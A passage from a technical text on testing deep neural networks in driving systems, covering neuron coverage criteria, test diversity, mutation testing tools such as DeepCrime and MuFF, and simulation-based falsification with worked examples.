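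This is evidence against treating high coverage as a sign of a good network. It is weaker evidence against treating it as a sign of a good test set, because Dong and colleagues used the same test images for every network trained on the same kind of data. Even in ordinary software, a program isn't more reliable just because a given set of tests runs more of its lines.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is neuron coverage a meaningful measure for testing deep neural networks?*, varied the tests instead, by adding a term to existing attack algorithms that favors images that activate more neurons. Raising neuron coverage made the test sets worse, because they found fewer defects, contained less natural images, and produced predictions concentrated in fewer classes.

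*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-driven test generation with methods that follow the gradient towards a wrong answer. The gradient methods found more failures and produced better data for retraining. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated these results with a larger network and sharper images. However, retraining on the gradient methods' images did not repair the failures that the coverage-driven methods had found, so the two approaches find partly different weaknesses.

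### Diverse inputs

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, asked whether testers would do better to ignore the neurons of the network under test and choose images that differ from each other. They used a separate, publicly available network to describe each image by a list of numbers, called features, that reflect shapes and colours. If the rows of a matrix $V$ contain the features of the chosen images, their geometric diversity is

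$$G = \det(V V^{\mathsf{T}})$$

$G$ is the squared volume of the shape that the feature lists span. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), $G$ is 1. If the second image instead has features (0.8, 0.6), which are closer to the first image's, $G$ falls to 0.36. $G$ is 0 for any set that contains duplicates or more images than features, so the score is useless for such sets.

Many wrong answers may have the same cause, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted groups of failures instead of single ones. They grouped misclassified images by their features, true class and predicted class, and treated each group as one fault. To check this, they retrained two networks on 85% of the images in a group. The first network then correctly classified 67% of the group's remaining images, compared with 28% of the images in other groups, and the second gave similar results. The failures in a group therefore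 have something like a shared cause, though the groups overlap a good deal.

The main experiment used six combinations of network and data set, and five sizes of test set from 100 to 1,000 images. For each of these 30 settings, the researchers drew 60 random test sets and checked whether those with higher scores revealed more faults.

| Score | Settings with a significant positive correlation, out of 30 |
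|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 |
| k-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage (two versions) | 3 and 0 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2 |

At the usual 5% significance level, chance would produce about one positive result in 30, so neuron coverage hardly did better than chance. Geometric diversity did far better, but its correlations with faults were modest. For four of the six combinations they were between 0.25 and 0.39, which leaves most of the variation in faults unexplained.

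The comparison may also favour diversity, because the same kind of image features determined both the diversity score and the groups of failures. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested for this by grouping all images, including the correctly classified ones. Test sets that covered more of these groups did not contain more faults, so variety alone does not explain the result. Diversity helps a tester find different kinds of failure, but in preliminary experiments neither diversity nor coverage correlated with the number of misclassified images.

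### When more tests lower the score

Yuan and colleagues (2023) tried to improve on the earlier criteria with NeuraL Coverage (NLC). They objected to thresholds and sections because neurons produce continuous values, and to counting neurons separately because neurons in a layer work together. NLC instead measures how widely the outputs spread and how they vary together. For a network whose layers $l$ have $m_l$ neurons each, it is

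$$\text{NLC} = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i,j} |\text{cov}(n_i, n_j)|$$

where $\text{cov}(n_i, n_j)$ is the covariance of two neurons' outputs over all tests. For a single neuron, this is just the variance.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC is not really a coverage criterion. They give the example of a neuron with outputs of 10 and −10 on two tests, for which the variance is 100. If the tester adds two tests with outputs of 5 and −5, the variance falls to

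$$\frac{100 + 100 + 25 + 25}{4} = 62.5$$

although the larger set contains everything that the smaller one did. With statement coverage this can't happen, because a new test cannot undo the running of a line.

Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5. If 10 and −10 come first, it reaches 100 and the other two tests are ignored. To see whether this matters in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled the order of real test images 20 times for each of three networks. For small images of objects, the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.84% to 4.22%, depending on the network. For the larger and more varied ImageNet photographs, they differed by 7.46% to 10.42%.

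Two further problems make the score hard to use. It has no upper limit, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop. The last layer also contributed more than 89% of the total in every case, which leaves little reason to measure all layers. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the sum of covariances with a determinant, much like geometric diversity, but acknowledge that this would not stop the score from falling.

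Kim and colleagues also question the comparison that Yuan and colleagues used to show that NLC was better than its rivals. The comparison assumed that a set of ordinary test images should rank above a set of slightly altered images that the network still classified the same way. To test this, Kim and colleagues planted faults in a network to produce 101 faulty versions. The ordinary images detected 44 of them and the altered ones 46. This small difference does not support the assumed ranking.

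### What supporters say

One defence of coverage is that it can guide a search even if it cannot show when testing is complete. Kim and colleagues accept this defence for NLC. *TensorFuzz* (2018) uses coverage in this way. It repeatedly alters inputs and keeps, as starting points for further changes, those that produce neuron outputs far from any seen before. For this use, the tester needs only a signal that an input is new.

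*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes failures found in this way to the deliberate search for harmful changes that usually accompanies coverage, rather than to coverage itself. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on digits with and without the term for neuron coverage. In three runs with the term, the tool found 776, 680 and 658 disagreements, compared with 871, 789 and 734 without it. Pei and colleagues consider the smaller numbers worthwhile because the images were more diverse. But they measured diversity as the average pixel difference between a generated image and its starting image. A larger difference may only mean that the tool changed the image more, not that it found failures with different causes.

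Another defence is that neuron coverage was too crude and that better criteria exist. In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) trace a network's answer backwards to find the neurons in each layer that contributed most to it, which they call the critical decision path. When they blocked the outputs of these neurons, the network's answer changed in 98.9% of cases on average. Their criteria group similar paths from the training data and measure how far the tests depart from them.

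To test whether the criteria respond to failures, Xie and colleagues replaced between 1% and 10% of the images in sets of 1,000 with images that the network got wrong. Path coverage rose more steadily with the share of failures than the older criteria did. For sets of 500 images, they also report an average correlation of 0.871 between one path criterion and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes. This correlation is of limited use, because a tester can measure the spread directly by counting the answers, and because SMIRK's detector has only one class, pedestrians.

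Kim and colleagues mention another method that correlates strongly with fault detection. It uses a separate network to compress each input into a few numbers, then measures how many combinations of these numbers the tests cover. The method describes the inputs instead of the tested network's neurons, so its success is stronger evidence for testing diverse inputs than for covering neurons. Cody and colleagues used a similar idea in their compressed-image regions for rotated digits. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl recommend using both input-based and neuron-based measures, and point out that measures tied to a network's structure are burdensome when developers keep changing the model.

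### A neuron is not a branch

A programmer writes a branch for a reason, such as rejecting a detection of a pedestrian in the air, so if no test takes the branch, the tester knows which behaviour is untested. A neuron gets its role from training, and usually nobody can say what a neuron that no test activates is for. Pei and colleagues illustrate their idea with neurons labelled "nose" and "red", but add in a footnote that such labels are not always possible.

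In their measurements of a digit classifier with 268 neurons, an image activated about 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit had 74 active neurons in common on average, and two images of different digits had 46. Activation therefore depends on what the image shows, but many neurons help to recognise several digits.

Failures can also come from combinations of neurons. In the tiny network, $h_1$ measures contrast correctly and $h_3$ responds to bright scenes. The network fails only when both are active in certain amounts. A real network has too many combinations to test them all. Even if each of the 268 neurons in the digit classifier could only be on or off, there would be 2²⁶⁸ patterns, or about 5 × 10⁸⁰.

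Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that the assumption that inputs covering the same part of a program behave alike also fails for neural networks. Dividing the space into smaller sections does not solve the problem. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* reports that images deliberately altered to fool the network occur throughout the finely divided space, while natural images are sparse. Many sections may therefore stay empty because no real camera image would reach them. A tester cannot tell whether an empty section is impossible to reach or merely untested, whereas a programmer can examine a branch of code that no input seems to reach and delete it if it is unnecessary.

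### Choosing which images to label first

Neuron outputs and confidence scores can still help testers decide which images to label first. A few days of test drives can produce a million unlabelled images, far more than people can label carefully. A team that can label only 500 will want many of those to reveal failures.

The simplest method is to label the images about which the network is least certain. If the network gives class $c$ a probability of $p_c$, one measure of uncertainty is

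$$1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

Feng and colleagues (2020) proposed DeepGini, which scores each test input by how uncertain the network is about its class. With two classes, the score is 0.5 if the network considers them equally likely and about 0.02 if it is 99% sure of one. They found that ranking inputs by this score put failures near the top more reliably than ranking by neuron coverage or surprise. Weiss and Tonella (2022) confirmed this in a study with 32,200 trained models, and found that ranking by the probability of the network's top answer worked equally well.

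A pedestrian detector reports no confidence for an image in which it finds nobody. YOLO-type detectors first produce many candidate rectangles and discard those that score below a threshold. Testers can therefore examine the discarded candidates too, and start with the images that have a candidate close to the threshold.

Uncertain images often include many near-duplicates, since a video of one half-hidden pedestrian may supply hundreds of them. Testers can avoid labelling near-duplicates by first collecting several thousand uncertain images and then choosing a diverse subset. Unfamiliarity alone is a poor guide to which images to label. With SMIRK, a team that labelled the most unfamiliar images first would have spent much of its effort on images of the construction worker, whom the pedestrian detector recognised.

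A queue sorted by uncertainty also puts confident mistakes last, so the team can set aside 100 of its 500 labels for images chosen at random. If confident mistakes make up 3% of all images, there is about a 95% chance that those 100 will include at least one.

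## Checking a test set by planting faults

Coverage records what happens inside a program while the tests run, but a test can run a faulty line without revealing the fault. Mutation testing directly checks whether tests reveal faults by planting some and seeing whether any test results change.

### Mutation testing for code

A mutant is a copy of the program with one small change. A test kills a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program, and a mutant that no test kills has survived. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants that the tests kill.

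SMIRK's time-to-collision rule sends an image to the detector if $d / v < 4$, where $d$ is the distance and $v$ is the closing speed. The two test cases used earlier were objects at 39 m and 40 m, both closing at 10 m/s. The original program sends an image only in the 39 m case.

| Mutant | 39 m at 10 m/s | 40 m at 10 m/s | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d / v \leq 4$ | image | image | killed |
| $d \times v < 4$ | no image | no image | killed |
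| $d / v < 5$ | image | image | killed |
| $d / 10 < 4$ | image | no image | survived |

The mutation score is 3/4, although the two tests achieve full branch coverage. One mutant survives because both tests use the same closing speed. Adding a test with an object at 39 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s kills it. The object is 7.8 seconds away and should trigger nothing, but the mutant computes 3.9 seconds and sends an image. No test can kill a mutant such as $d < 4v$, because it gives the same result as the original whenever the distance is shrinking. Testers call such mutants equivalent and try to leave them out of the score.

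Planting faults to check a test set rests on two hypotheses from the 1970s (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025, *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*). The competent programmer hypothesis is that people usually write nearly correct code, so real faults resemble small changes. The coupling effect hypothesis is that tests sensitive enough to reveal simple errors also reveal more complex ones. The evidence for ordinary code is good. A 2014 study of several Java projects found that test sets with higher mutation scores, meaning they detected a larger share of the planted faults, also detected more real faults. A 2021 study at Google found that tests written to detect planted faults also detected real bugs in production systems.

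*What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) warns that these hypotheses do not carry over easily to trained components. Researchers have adapted the method by changing a network after training or by changing what goes into the training.

### Changing the network after training

*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed eight mutation operators, or rules for making mutants, that act on a trained network. Some add random noise to the weights (the parameters that connect neurons) or shuffle them. Others block a neuron's output, reverse its sign or swap two neurons, and the rest alter whole layers. The paper also proposed eight operators that change the training data or the training program, but the later tool DeepMutation++ kept only changes to trained networks, which need no retraining.

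The usual definition of killing is too lenient here. In a set of 10,000 images, almost any change to the network will turn at least one right answer into a wrong one, so weak and strong test sets alike kill nearly every mutant. Ma and colleagues therefore count classes. An image kills class $c$ of a mutant if the original network correctly assigns the image to $c$ and the mutant does not. With a set of mutants $M$, a set of classes $C$ and a test set $T$, the score is

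$$\text{MS}(T, M) = \frac{\sum_{m \in M} |\text{KilledClasses}(T, m)|}{|M|\,|C|}$$

If a mutant of a digit classifier misclassifies one seven and two nines, the tests have killed two of its ten classes. Counting killed classes makes no difference for SMIRK's detector, which has only one class. Ma and colleagues also discard mutants with a very high error rate.

They stress that their operators are not meant to imitate human mistakes. Developers do not shuffle a network's weights by accident, for example, so a test set that kills many of these mutants may still miss the faults developers introduce.

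### Changing the training

Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) based the operators in their tool, *DeepCrime*, on real faults. Their main source was a taxonomy of 92 fault types that their group had published in 2020, drawn from 1,059 discussions on the programming sites Stack Overflow and GitHub and from interviews with 20 developers. From this taxonomy and two other studies, they derived 35 operators, leaving out faults that crash the program because any test would reveal those. DeepCrime implements 24 of the operators. Some mislabel training examples, delete them or add noise to them. Others change the number of passes through the data, reduce the size of each parameter adjustment, or replace the formula that measures the error during training.

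The tool then has to train each mutant from scratch. Two training runs of the same program produce networks that disagree on some images, so a different answer from the mutant does not prove that the test revealed the planted fault. DeepCrime therefore trains the original and the mutated program 20 times each and compares the two sets of accuracy scores. The test set kills the mutant if the difference is statistically significant ($p < 0.05$) and the effect size, Cohen's $d$, is at least 0.5.

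Suppose that 20 normally trained detectors find 97.0% of the pedestrians in a test set on average, and 20 detectors trained with some wrong labels find 96.6%. The standard deviation within each group is 0.5 percentage points. Cohen's $d$ is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{97.0 - 96.6}{0.5} = 0.8$$

DeepCrime computes significance with a generalised linear model, but a t-test is easier to do by hand. With $n$ = 20 models in each group,

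$$t = d\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}} = 0.8 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 2.5$$

which corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.016. If the wrong labels made no difference, a gap this large would appear in fewer than 2 of 100 such experiments. The test set therefore kills the mutant. On an easier test set the gap might be only 0.15 points. Then $d$ is 0.3, $p$ is about 0.35, and the mutant survives. Comparing one original with one mutated detector would be unreliable even on the harder set, because the mutated one would score higher about 29% of the time if the scores are normally distributed.

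With 20 models per group, a t-test finds a significant difference only if $d$ is at least about 0.64, so the effect-size condition excludes no significant results. The condition would matter with 200 models per group, where a $d$ of 0.2 is significant.

This verdict depends on average accuracy, which can hide poor performance on small groups of images. Half-visible pedestrians make up about half a percent of SMIRK's verification images. If a planted fault cut their detection rate from 84% to 50%, the average would fall by only 0.17 percentage points, and the mutant would survive under the spread assumed above. Testers who score that group separately have a better chance of killing the mutant.

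Most of DeepCrime's operators have a setting, such as the share of training data to delete, and the mutation score depends on how small a change the tests can reveal. Let $K(S)$ be the settings of an operator that data set $S$ kills. The score for that operator is

$$\text{MS} = \frac{|K(\text{test}) \cap K(\text{train})|}{|K(\text{train})|}$$

Humbatova and colleagues measure a test set against the training data because the network is most sensitive to the examples it learned from. In their example, the training data reveal the fault once the tool has deleted 5% of the examples, while the test set reveals it only from 25%. The tool can delete up to 99%, so the test set reveals the fault over a range of 74 percentage points and the training data over 94, which gives a score of 0.74/0.94, or 0.79.

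### Strong and weak test sets

A useful mutation score should be clearly lower for a poor test set than for a good one. Humbatova and colleagues checked this with four networks. They used the full test sets as the strong ones and made weak ones by removing the most revealing inputs. For the digit classifier, for example, they kept only the 4,813 of 10,000 images that the network classified with a confidence of 1.

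| Network's task | DeepMutation++, weak set | DeepMutation++, strong set | DeepCrime, weak set | DeepCrime, strong set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Recognising speakers | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Steering a simulated car | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Estimating gaze direction | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

DeepCrime separates the sets far better, but the weak sets were extreme, and real test sets usually differ in subtler ways. Two coverage criteria also gave the weak sets lower scores, so the experiment does not show that mutation scores are a better guide than coverage.

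This method takes a lot of computing time. The full study, which included a fifth network, covered 670 mutants and took 13,400 training runs. Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, cite a case in which DeepCrime needed more than 123 hours for one small digit classifier.

*MuFF* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) returns to changing trained networks, which avoids retraining. It reports that the existing operators gave unstable results. Two separate applications of the neuron-reversing operator to the same digit classifier produced mutants whose accuracy differed by 44 percentage points. Mutation therefore has to be repeated even without retraining.

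Their tool, MuFF, uses gentler operators that shrink selected weights without changing their sign:

$$w' = w(1 - \lambda)$$

It applies the change to 20 separately trained networks and repeats this until the average accuracy is stable. It then searches for small values of $\lambda$ that produce mutants the training data can still kill, since large changes produce mutants that any test set kills.

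Kim and colleagues measured sensitivity, the share of the mutation score lost when the weak test set replaces the strong one. Sensitivity averaged about 77% for MuFF, 52% for DeepCrime and 17% for DeepMutation++ over the same four tasks. MuFF took an average of 339 seconds per mutant, compared with 20,545 seconds (5.7 hours) for DeepCrime. DeepCrime took 11 hours per mutant for the steering network.

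A tester can also use surviving mutants to improve a test set, as with the extra test for the time-to-collision rule. *DeepMetis* (2021) automates this by searching for new inputs that raise the score on DeepCrime's mutants. Whether the added tests find real faults depends on how closely the mutants resemble those faults.

### Do mutants behave like real faults?

Ahmed and colleagues compared mutants from DeepCrime and DeepMutation++ with 86 reported faults, 67 in training programs and 19 in training data. They trained each version five times. For every test input $t$, they computed the killing probability $K(t)$, the share of runs in which the original network was right and the changed one wrong. The coupling strength between a mutant $m$ and a real fault $f$ is

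$$\text{CS} = \frac{\sum_t \min(K_m(t), K_f(t))}{\sum_t K_m(t)}$$

The coupling strength is 1 if every input that reveals the mutant is at least as likely to reveal the real fault. Suppose one image has a killing probability of 0.8 for the mutant and 0.4 for the fault, and a second image has 0.2 for the mutant and 0.6 for the fault. The coupling strength is then (0.4 + 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.6.

DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults, with ties counted in their favour. Its best operators reached a median of about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for DeepMutation++'s best operator. A stricter measure, which also counts inputs that reveal the real fault but not the mutant, gave medians of only 0.15 to 0.25 for DeepCrime's operators. DeepCrime's mutants are therefore more realistic than DeepMutation++'s, but still rough substitutes for real faults. Both tools did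 worse on faults in the data than on faults in the program.

Part of DeepCrime's advantage may come from retraining. Any retrained network gets some borderline images wrong that the original got right, even without a planted fault. The networks with real faults and DeepCrime's mutants all came from separate training runs, so they may share such errors. Ahmed and colleagues did not include MuFF, so their comparison does not show whether MuFF's faster mutants are realistic.

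More recent work aims to use fewer mutants. Ahmed and Makedonski score each operator setting by how hard its mutants are to kill and how closely they match real faults, then drop the low-scoring settings. This removed up to 55.6% of the mutants while keeping the typical quality of the rest. If all mutants took equally long, that maximum reduction would cut the 123 hours to about 55, which is still long for a small digit classifier. *TensorMutation* (2026) explores learned changes to the weights.

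### How real are the "real" faults?

Such comparisons need collections of real faults. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined five collections containing 490 faults, of which 305 were suitable for analysis. They checked whether the faulty code, the fix and the training data matched the original report, and whether the data were realistic. Only 47 of the 305 (15.4%) met all of these conditions. The faulty code matched the report in 52.8% of cases and the fix in 72.8%, and the data were realistic in 42.6%.

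About 84% of the analysed faults come from Stack Overflow, where posts often leave out the data or part of the code, so anyone building a benchmark from them has to supply what is missing. In one post, a user asked about a network that predicted the toxicity of chemicals. The benchmark's makers did not have the data, so they took the list of correct answers printed in the question, arranged it in eight columns, and used that as the training set.

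Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce 90 faults, made up of the 47 and others that did not require realistic data because they concerned only array dimensions. They reproduced 49, of which 46 behaved consistently over 20 runs.

These results also weaken the evidence on mutants. Three of the four collections that Ahmed and colleagues used are among the five examined here, and only 42 of the 142 faults analysed in those three met all the conditions. They made their own selection, so the share in their sample may differ, but some of their "real" faults were probably partly invented by the people who collected them.

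DeepCrime's operators could fully imitate 62 of the 305 faults, about 20%. This figure understates the tool's range, because one collection consists of array-dimension faults, which usually crash the program, and another uses software that DeepCrime does not support. In the other three collections, the operators could fully imitate 61 of 142 faults, or 43%. Many real faults also combine several mistakes, whereas DeepCrime plants one at a time.

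### Mistakes and missing data

The analogy with code works best for the training program, where a developer can make a mistake in a particular line, such as typing the wrong learning rate or forgetting a layer. The competent programmer hypothesis is reasonable there. Planting such a mistake and retraining the model shows whether the test set would reveal it.

Mutation testing works less well for the network's own weaknesses. Programmers can fix a program until it passes its tests before planting faults, but a trained detector usually still fails some tests at that point. Ma and colleagues leave out any image that the original network gets wrong. For SMIRK's detector, this would exclude the half-visible pedestrians it missed at close range. Mutation testing measures whether a test set can reveal that a model has become worse, but a high score doesn't mean that the model was good to begin with.

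Many harmful behaviours also happen because nobody collected the relevant training data, as when SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected the construction worker. DeepCrime can delete training data, but it deletes the same proportion from every class. In a set with one class, this makes all kinds of pedestrian rarer without removing any completely. SMIRK's developers could plant a more relevant fault by deleting every image of one of the three figures used for training, retraining 20 times, and checking whether the test set detects the fault.

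However, deleting training images cannot imitate the absence of something they never showed. If neither the training images nor the test images show anyone with an umbrella, for example, DeepCrime's score would not reveal the gap. The score measures the test set against the training data, so the test set can still score a perfect 1.

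## Searching for failures in closed-loop simulation

Most of the tests described so far are offline tests, which give the detector an image and score its output. A closed-loop test runs the detector inside a real or simulated car, where each output can affect the next image. Closed-loop tests take longer, but a computer can search a large range of simulated situations for ones where the car hits someone.

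### Why image scores do not settle system safety

Suppose that a detector misses the pedestrian in 5% of images. Ten misses in a row last one second at SMIRK's rate of 10 images a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m in that time. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is

$$0.05^{10} \approx 10^{-13}$$

or about one in ten trillion. Now suppose instead that the misses share a cause, as with the faded "No Entry" signs earlier. The detector misses everyone in one type of coat, who make up 5% of pedestrians, and nobody else. When someone in such a coat steps into the road, ten misses in a row are certain. Both detectors score 95% in an offline test. Weaker links between images also matter. If each miss makes a miss in the next image 90% likely, the probability of ten in a row from any given image is 0.05 × 0.9⁹, or about 2%.

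Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, found errors that clustered in this way. They trained a small network to recognise cows for an emergency brake in a driving simulator, and it reached 95% accuracy on validation images. They then varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the image. Many of the errors fell in one corner of this range. The car hit the cow in most of the simulated drives that used misclassified images.

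Other errors do no harm. In a second system that Dreossi and colleagues tested, a radar handled everything closer than 30 m, so it did not matter that the network failed to recognise a car 4.88 m ahead. Offline scoring gives this error the same weight as one that leads to a crash.

### Offline and closed-loop verdicts compared

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) measured how often offline and online tests disagree. They used three publicly available networks that output a steering angle from camera images. A simulator produced 90 scenarios, enough to cover every pairwise combination of values across 32 attributes such as weather and road type.

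In the offline test, each network received images from a simulated car that followed the road correctly, and it passed if its average error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car itself and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed closed-loop only | Failed both | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
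| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60.0% |

The offline test revealed only 74 of the 224 closed-loop failures. The two scenarios that failed only offline were borderline, and the car stayed in its lane only because the road was short.

In one scenario, the network's error stayed below 1 degree on every image, but the car still drifted more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane. Small errors in the same direction add up, while errors that alternate between left and right largely cancel out. The average error size does not distinguish between these two cases.

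The amount of disagreement depends on the offline error limit, which was probably too lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5 degrees as the error that takes a car at 30 km/h a metre off course in 2.7 seconds. That distance is correct if the car travels in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course, but if its front wheels stay turned 2.5 degrees too far, it follows a curve and ends up about 4 m away. The researchers report that halving the limit changed the counts, but offline testing still gave more optimistic results. All three networks also failed at least 80% of the closed-loop tests, so the study is weak evidence of how often the methods would disagree on a good network.

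A closed-loop test took up to 30 minutes, so Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions in which the offline result could replace it. They found no reliable ones. Their best rule for predicting when the two results would agree applied to one network on straight roads with a paved surface alongside, and it was right 71% of the time.

### How a search works

Random simulations of a good system mostly end safely. Search-based testing uses the results of earlier simulations to choose later ones that are more likely to fail. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, apply it to an open-source driving system in a scenario where a pedestrian crosses a straight road in front of the car. The search works as follows:

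1. Describe the scenario with a few numbers and give each a permitted range. Here they are the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed, and how far away the car is when the pedestrian starts to walk.
2. Define a failure. The car fails if it comes within 1 m of the pedestrian while it is still moving.
3. Define a fitness, which measures how close a run came to failing. The smallest distance between car and pedestrian is a common choice.
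4. Create a first generation of 20 scenarios spread over the permitted ranges, and simulate them.
5. Choose pairs of scenarios, favouring those that came closest to failing. Mix their numbers to make new scenarios, and change some of the numbers slightly at random.
6. Simulate the new scenarios, keep the fittest, and return to step 5 until time runs out.
7. Group similar failures and report the groups.

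The search needs the fitness score because a pass or fail result doesn't show which passing runs came closest to failing. A car that stops 2 m from the pedestrian passes, as does one that stops 20 m away, but the first run is a better starting point for finding a failure. One scenario may come close to failing because the car is fast, and another because the pedestrian starts late. Combining them can produce a scenario that has both features and ends in a crash.

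Sorokin and colleagues compared four ways of running the search, each with three hours of computing time. The first used only a detailed simulator, and the second used only a simpler, faster one. The third used a model trained on earlier runs to predict the fitness, and skipped the simulation when the prediction was clear enough. The fourth was their own tool, SimFusion, which uses the simple simulator only where it predicts that the detailed one would give the same verdict. The researchers confirmed all failures in the detailed simulator and averaged the counts over six runs.

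| Method | Scenarios tried | Failures found | Share of failure groups found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 663 | 17 | 23% |
| Detailed simulator | 360 | 76 | 60% |
| Predicted fitness | 310 | 164 | 11% |
| SimFusion | 410 | 247 | 94% |

The search with predicted fitness found more than twice as many failures as the search that used only the detailed simulator, but its failures fell into far fewer groups. A team that only counted failures would have preferred the search that found fewer kinds of problems. The groups depend on how the testers describe a failure, in this case by features such as the smallest distance and the car's top speed.

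### From a written requirement to a number

Testers can also derive the fitness directly from a requirement. They first write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic for measured quantities such as distance and speed. For example, "the car stays more than 1 m from the pedestrian for the next three seconds" becomes

$$\varphi = G_{[0,3]}\,\big(d(t) > 1\big)$$

where $G$ means "at all times in this interval" and $d(t)$ is the distance in metres. The robustness $\rho$ measures by how much a run satisfies or violates the requirement. For this formula, it is the smallest margin at any time:

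$$\rho = \min_{0 \leq t \leq 3} \big(d(t) - 1\big)$$

The car from earlier travels at 50 km/h, needs half a second to apply the brakes and then slows at 8 m/s². Suppose it decides to brake when a pedestrian is standing 22 m ahead.

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ (m) | 22.0 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Margin $d - 1$ (m) | 21.0 | 14.1 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

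The car stops 3 m from the pedestrian, so the robustness is 2.0. If the detector recognises the pedestrian one image later, the car travels another 1.4 m before braking and the robustness falls to 0.6. With a delay of two images, the robustness is −0.8 and the run violates the requirement.

Falsification is the search for a run with negative robustness. An optimisation program varies the starting conditions and inputs, simulates the result, and tries to make $\rho$ as small as possible. In the example, the program can use the fall from 2.0 to 0.6 as evidence that later detection brings the car closer to a violation, even though both runs pass.

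The same approach works for longer requirements. The robustness of "A and B" is the smaller of the values for A and B, the robustness of "A or B" is the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. For "at some time", the program takes the largest value over the interval instead of the smallest. If a requirement combines distances with speeds, the testers have to choose a scale for each, because otherwise the result depends on whether they measure speed in metres per second or kilometres per hour.

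### Dividing the search between the car and the network

Falsification becomes much harder when the inputs include camera images. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, and no search can explore all their combinations. Dreossi and colleagues therefore divided the search in two. They demonstrated this on a simulated emergency braking system that used radar to detect obstacles up to 30 m away. For obstacles further away, an image classifier put the system into warning mode. The requirement was that the car never hit a stationary car ahead.

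They first replaced the classifier with an imaginary perfect one and found the combinations of starting speed and distance at which the car still crashed. They then repeated this with an imaginary classifier that was always wrong. Combinations that were safe with the perfect classifier but not with the always-wrong one formed the region of uncertainty, where the outcome depends on the real network. This step needs only a starting speed and distance, so no images are required.

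Next, they generated images for that region by placing a car on a picture of a desert road and varying the car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They classified 1,000 evenly spread samples with the network and interpolated between the results to map where it was likely to fail. For AlexNet, an image classifier, the map showed failures when the car was in the middle of the road rather than in a lane.

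Finally, they ran the whole system in the situations where the map predicted an error. With a starting speed of 25 mph and a distance of 40 m, the robustness was −24.60, which means a crash. Another crash occurred at 27 mph and 45 m, with a robustness of −23.86. When the researchers moved the car in the second image sideways so that AlexNet recognised it, the robustness rose to 9.09 and the crash disappeared, so the network's error had caused the crash. Some other candidates were safe, such as 28 mph and 50 m, where the robustness was 9.93.

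The method tests the network only where its output could matter, but it can find only errors that appear in the chosen images. Those images vary three numbers on one desert road, which leaves out most of what a camera records. The method also assumes that a classifier that is always right and one that is always wrong produce the two extremes of the system's behavior. If the brakes respond badly to a detector that keeps finding and losing the same obstacle, a crash could occur in a situation that the method had ruled out.

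### Searching for the most likely failure

A search that only tries to cause a crash may find one that requires a very strange series of events. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely crash instead. Their method needs a model of how often each disturbance occurs, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's sudden stop. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ the state of the simulation and $E$ the set of failures, the aim is

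$$\max_{x_0, x_1, \dots} \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that the run ends in } E$$

Suppose that at each of ten steps a pedestrian keeps walking with probability 0.9 and stops abruptly with probability 0.01. A crash that requires one abrupt stop has a probability of 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.004. A crash that requires three has a probability of about 0.0000005, so the search should report the one-stop crash.

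Lee and colleagues treat this as a game in which a program chooses the disturbances and collects a reward:

- At each step, it receives $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, which is more negative for unlikely disturbances. Adding up the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.
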